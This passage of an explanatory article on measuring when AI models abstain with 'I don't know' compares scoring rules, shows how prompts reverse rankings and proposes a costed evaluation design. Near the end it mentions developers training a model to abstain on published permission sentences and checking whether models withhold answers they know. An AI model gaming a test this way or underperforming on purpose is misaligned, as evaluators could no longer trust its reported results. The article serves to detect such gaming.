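| SimpleQA | No | F-score |
| SimpleQA Verified, Epoch AI's version | Yes, to discourage it | Accuracy |
| *AA-Omniscience* | Yes, to permit it | Right minus wrong |
| TRAPSBench | No in one run, yes in another | Accuracy combined with selective abstention |

When Artificial Analysis introduced *AA-Omniscience* in November 2025, a model that never answered would have scored zero and come fourth out of 36. That strategy is no longer competitive with the best models. On the September 2026 leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra led with 44 points, one ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, although Fable had the highest accuracy, at 67%.

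The company also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on that leaderboard, at 1%. A model that never answered would have a rate of zero. In a newer version of the test, Artificial Analysis gives Gemini 4 Argon the lowest rate, at 4%, but the rate doesn't show how many right answers the model withheld.

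Combining this rate with accuracy can slightly lower a model's score when it answers one more question correctly. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on the test makes up 10% of the company's overall index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. Suppose a model gets 67 out of 100 questions right and 24 wrong, and abstains on nine. Its hallucination rate is 24/33, or 73%. If it answered one of those nine correctly, the rate would rise to 24/32, or 75%, because the denominator counts only the questions it didn't get right. If both parts enter the index as plain percentages, the model would gain 0.10 points for accuracy and lose 0.11 for hallucination.

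### How the ranking can reverse

The prompt and the scoring rule can each change which model scores higher. Suppose an evaluator gives two models the same 100 questions, once with permission to abstain and once without.

| Invented example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Silent prompt: right / wrong / abstained | 60 / 38 / 2 | 52 / 18 / 30 |
| With permission: right / wrong / abstained | 57 / 8 / 35 | 50 / 14 / 36 |
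| Accuracy, silent prompt | 60% | 52% |
| Points if an error costs 1, silent prompt | 22 | 34 |
| Points if an error costs 1, with permission | 49 | 36 |

Model A is more accurate under the silent prompt. Subtracting a point for each error puts B ahead, because A gives 20 more wrong answers and only eight more right ones. B is the better choice under that prompt whenever an error does more than 0.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good. With permission to abstain, A scores higher under both rules. A developer who controls the system prompt should probably choose A, while B is safer for people who type only a question.

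The scoring rule can matter just as much with real models. In Haas and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 4 got about 19% of the questions right and 16% wrong, and abstained on the rest. Among the 13 models, it ranked ninth on accuracy and seventh on F-score. Recalculating the scores with a one-point penalty for each error moves it to fourth, and a three-point penalty moves it to first. But the three-point penalty also makes every model's score negative, so a model that never answered would have ranked above all 13.

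### A combined score that requires selective abstention

A penalty for errors works well when every question has an answer. For their mixture of answerable and unanswerable videos, Pramono and colleagues designed a different score:

score = accuracy × max(0, correct abstention − false abstention)

Accuracy here is the share of answerable tests the model gets right. The term in brackets is how much more often the model abstains on unanswerable tests than on answerable ones, or zero if the difference is negative.

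The score is the correct abstention rate minus the false abstention rate. A model that always abstains scores zero because both rates are 100%, and one that never abstains scores zero because both are 0%, however accurate it is. A model that abstains on a random half of the tests also scores zero. To score well, a model has to answer correctly when the video shows enough and abstain when it doesn't.

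With the silent prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average rates give 0.72 × (0.30 − 0.015), or about 0.21. With the guided prompt, they give 0.72 × (0.83 − 0.042), or about 0.57. The published scores, 0.199 and 0.564, are slightly lower because each is the average of four scores, one for each set of videos and questions, rather than the product of the average rates. With the silent prompt, the four scores ranged from 0.114 on clips that stop too early to 0.325 on impossible questions about the complete versions of those clips.

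The prompt also changed which model came first. Gemini 2.5 Flash led under the silent prompt, at 0.292, while a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro set to reason less led under the guided prompt, at 0.568.

This score still rewards guessing on hard but answerable tests. Neither a wrong answer nor "I don't know" adds to accuracy, but "I don't know" also raises false abstention. Suppose a model gets 72 out of 100 answerable tests right and the other 28 wrong, and correctly abstains on 83% of the unanswerable ones. Its score is 0.72 × 0.83, or 0.60. If it replaced 20 of its wrong answers with "I don't know", its score would fall to 0.72 × (0.83 − 0.20), or 0.45, even though it made 20 fewer errors. The score works best when the answerable tests are easy. When they are hard, an evaluator should also report how many answers were wrong.

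### A sounder design

A better evaluation would give each model the same questions with five prompts: one that doesn't mention abstaining, one with a neutral sentence allowing the answer "I don't know", and three with confidence targets of 50%, 75% and 90%. Using the same questions ensures that differences in difficulty don't explain the gap. The neutral sentence separates the effect of permission from the effect of urging, which Pramono and colleagues' two prompts can't do. The three targets show whether the model abstains more as the target rises or only reacts to the mention of abstaining.

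Evaluators should write several paraphrases of the prompt for each condition before seeing any results. They should report the range across paraphrases as well as the average, so that one lucky or unlucky wording is less likely to mislead readers. Epoch AI tested nine instructions, and the question with no instruction, on 12 models before choosing its prompt. It was looking for the wording that suited its purpose, but the same procedure could show how much the elicitation gap depends on wording.

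About half of the questions should be answerable, and where possible each should closely resemble an unanswerable one. These controls let the evaluator check whether permission just makes the model decline more questions of both kinds. hamel.dev's *How do we evaluate a model's ability to express uncertainty*, a guide for people who build AI products, also recommends roughly equal numbers and passes a model only if it handles both kinds correctly. Since unanswerable questions are much rarer in most real uses, the evaluator should report results for the two groups separately so that readers can weight them for their own use.

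For multiple-choice questions, the evaluator should test one version with "I don't know" as an extra option and another with a neutral extra option, with the same instruction in both. If a model picks the neutral option almost as often as "I don't know", its apparent abstentions may be a reaction to the longer list. A random word is a risky control because a model may treat it as a substitute for "I don't know", as one did with "Cerulean". An ordinary, plainly wrong answer would avoid that problem.

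Evaluators can also vary the reply format for open-ended questions, which have no list of options. Pramono and colleagues ran a third version of their test in which models had to put their reasoning and final answer into labeled fields, with no mention of abstaining. This changed the combined score only slightly for most models, but LLaVA-Video-7B's correct abstention fell from 35% to 15%, so part of its unprompted abstention depended on having no required format.

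Finally, the evaluator should ask the answerable questions again in new conversations, without any option to abstain, to check whether the model withheld answers it knew. Asking each question about ten times would keep lucky guesses from distorting the result.

### What the design costs

The table shows one possible budget for 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions.

| Condition | Questions | Wordings × repeats | Replies per model |
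|---|---|---|---|
| Silent prompt | 1,000 | 5 × 3 | 15,000 |
| Neutral permission | 1,000 | 5 × 3 | 15,000 |
| Three confidence targets | 1,000 | 3 × 3 | 9,000 |
| Neutral extra option or different format | 1,000 | 1 × 3 | 3,000 |
| Best guess required | 500 | 1 × 10 | 5,000 |
| Total | | | 47,000 |

The budget covers only one wording for each confidence target. Even so, it requires nearly twice as many replies as TRAPSBench, which collected about 25,000 from most models and more than 387,000 in total. Someone also has to grade every reply, usually with another model, and check a sample by hand in each condition. This is practical for short factual questions but would be far too expensive for tasks that take an AI agent hours.

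Repeating the same questions doesn't remove the error that comes from testing a limited number of them. If a model abstains on about half of 500 unanswerable questions, its true abstention rate on questions of that kind could easily be four percentage points higher or lower, and only adding more questions can narrow that range.

A much smaller version would use one prompt that doesn't mention abstaining, one that adds a neutral sentence permitting it, and one required guess on each answerable question, for a total of 2,500 replies per model. It would still measure the gap and give a rough idea of whether the model abstained on the right questions, but it couldn't show how much the results depended on wording or format.

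Whichever version evaluators use, they should publish the exact prompts and the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions in each condition. Readers can then apply whatever penalty they choose. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, another public version of those tests, already reports all three shares along with the F-score. When its developers tested GPT-5-nano, the model attempted 42.2% of the questions, the same share Haas and colleagues reported, so abstention rates can be reproducible when the conditions match.

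A leaderboard with room for only one number should report the silent-prompt score, with a stated penalty for errors, because some people don't know to ask for caution. Where there is room, the elicitation gap should appear next to it. Evaluators should also keep some of their permission sentences private, because developers could train a model to abstain whenever it sees a published one. A much larger gap with the published sentences than with the private ones would suggest this kind of training.
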